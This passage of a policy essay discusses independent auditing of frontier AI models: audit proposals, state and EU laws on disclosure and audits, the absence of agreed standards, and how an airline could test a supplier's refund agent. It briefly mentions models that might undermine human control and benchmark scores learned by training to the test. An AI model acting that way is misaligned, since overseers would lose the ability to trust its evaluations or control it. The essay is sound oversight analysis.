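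Companies that need to protect secrets have better reason to control an auditor's access than to refuse it. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. An auditor could read the most sensitive files on site, give the company's board a full report, and publish a shorter one.

Cost and the shortage of auditors are harder to answer. Deep audits take the time of people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly without a fall in quality, but those aims conflict. Their safeguards include a body that oversees auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before someone moves between a developer and an auditor. They also want alternatives to having the audited company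 pay. These measures are sensible, though several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, and may gain from the demand the proposal would create.

### What the law requires

Laws on frontier AI ask more for disclosure than for independent checking:

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and describe in it how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved before a new model's release. The law doesn't require an audit. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.
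- **New York's RAISE Act**, which takes effect in January 2027, covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. It doesn't require annual independent audits either.
- **Illinois's SB 315** does require them, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to do so.
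- **The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI** is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, developers who sign it agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They may do without them if the model is demonstrably similar in safety to one already assessed, or if they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. Deadlines for a first report of a serious incident run from two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

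The exception for developers who look for an auditor and cannot find one is realistic because auditors are scarce, but it also means that developers can go unchecked for the same reason.

American developers write their own safety frameworks. An auditor can verify that a company did what it promised in its framework, but a company that promised little could pass easily. Validation would require someone to decide whether the framework is good enough. Holloway and Graydon gave a similar warning about using DO-178C alone where developers write their own requirements.

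These audit rules are unlikely to apply to the airline's supplier unless it also trains frontier models. They cover catastrophic risk, not errors such as refunding 120 euros to the wrong person.

### No agreed standard, and a product that changes

An auditor of a frontier model has no rules or objectives comparable to the accounting rules an accountant checks a company's books against, or the list of objectives a reviewer uses under DO-178C. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to prove or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it.

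Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, would therefore put less effort into verifying claims and more into producing and publishing evidence. Other companies could then try the same methods, scientists outside the industry could dispute the conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators do good work. The November assessment shows how hard it is to publish evidence, since Anthropic's redactions removed most of the best of it. But Cotra seems right to put evidence before verification. The aviation committee could write down objectives in 2011 because it had decades of shared experience with software that people could read.

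The other difficulty is that a review can be out of date by the time it is published. METR published its review of the research risks from Anthropic's 15 July models on 5 November, 16 weeks later. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users' behaviour can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when one of them changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance at regular intervals, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use automatic monitoring for the rest.

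Independent verification suits the airline's agent quite well, because an outside organisation's approval of the refund guard can remain valid when the model changes, although the rate of wrong refund decisions must then be measured again. Keeping the checkers separate from the developers still works for both the guard and the error rate, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the model's weights.

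### What the airline can ask its supplier

Suppose the airline buys the whole agent, with its four sub-agents and the refund guard, from a company that uses a hosted model. The supplier says that an independent laboratory has tested it. Before giving that much weight, the airline should ask:

- Which versions of the model, prompts and harness did the laboratory test?
- Who chose the test conversations, and had the supplier seen them beforehand?
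- Who paid, and did any of the payment depend on the result?
- Could the testers read the guard's code and the run records, or only talk to the agent?
- Could the supplier remove anything from the report, and did it?
- Which changes cancel the result, and how soon will the supplier announce them?

A supplier might reasonably refuse to show the airline its prompts. It could still show them to a tester under a confidentiality agreement, and the tester could tell the airline whether anything withheld from the report affected the conclusion. If the supplier won't allow that, the tester can at least use the agent as a customer would and try to get a refund above the limit.

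The airline would do better to hire the tester itself. The tester could draw 300 varied conversations from the airline's records, remove personal details, and keep the conversations from the supplier. Judging them would take about ten hours at two minutes each. No failures in all 300 would support a failure rate below 1%. The tester should send the results to the airline and the supplier at the same time, so that neither can soften them before the other sees them.

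Those ten hours cover verification against the refund policy. For validation, the tester should also spend a day with the clerks who handle complaints, who may know that the policy itself is wrong about divorced couples or children travelling alone. The contract should let the airline keep using the old version until the tester has finished testing a new one, and it should specify who pays for those tests. If the supplier's model provider can withdraw the old version at short notice, the supplier can't guarantee this, and the airline needs enough clerks to handle refunds while the agent is switched off.
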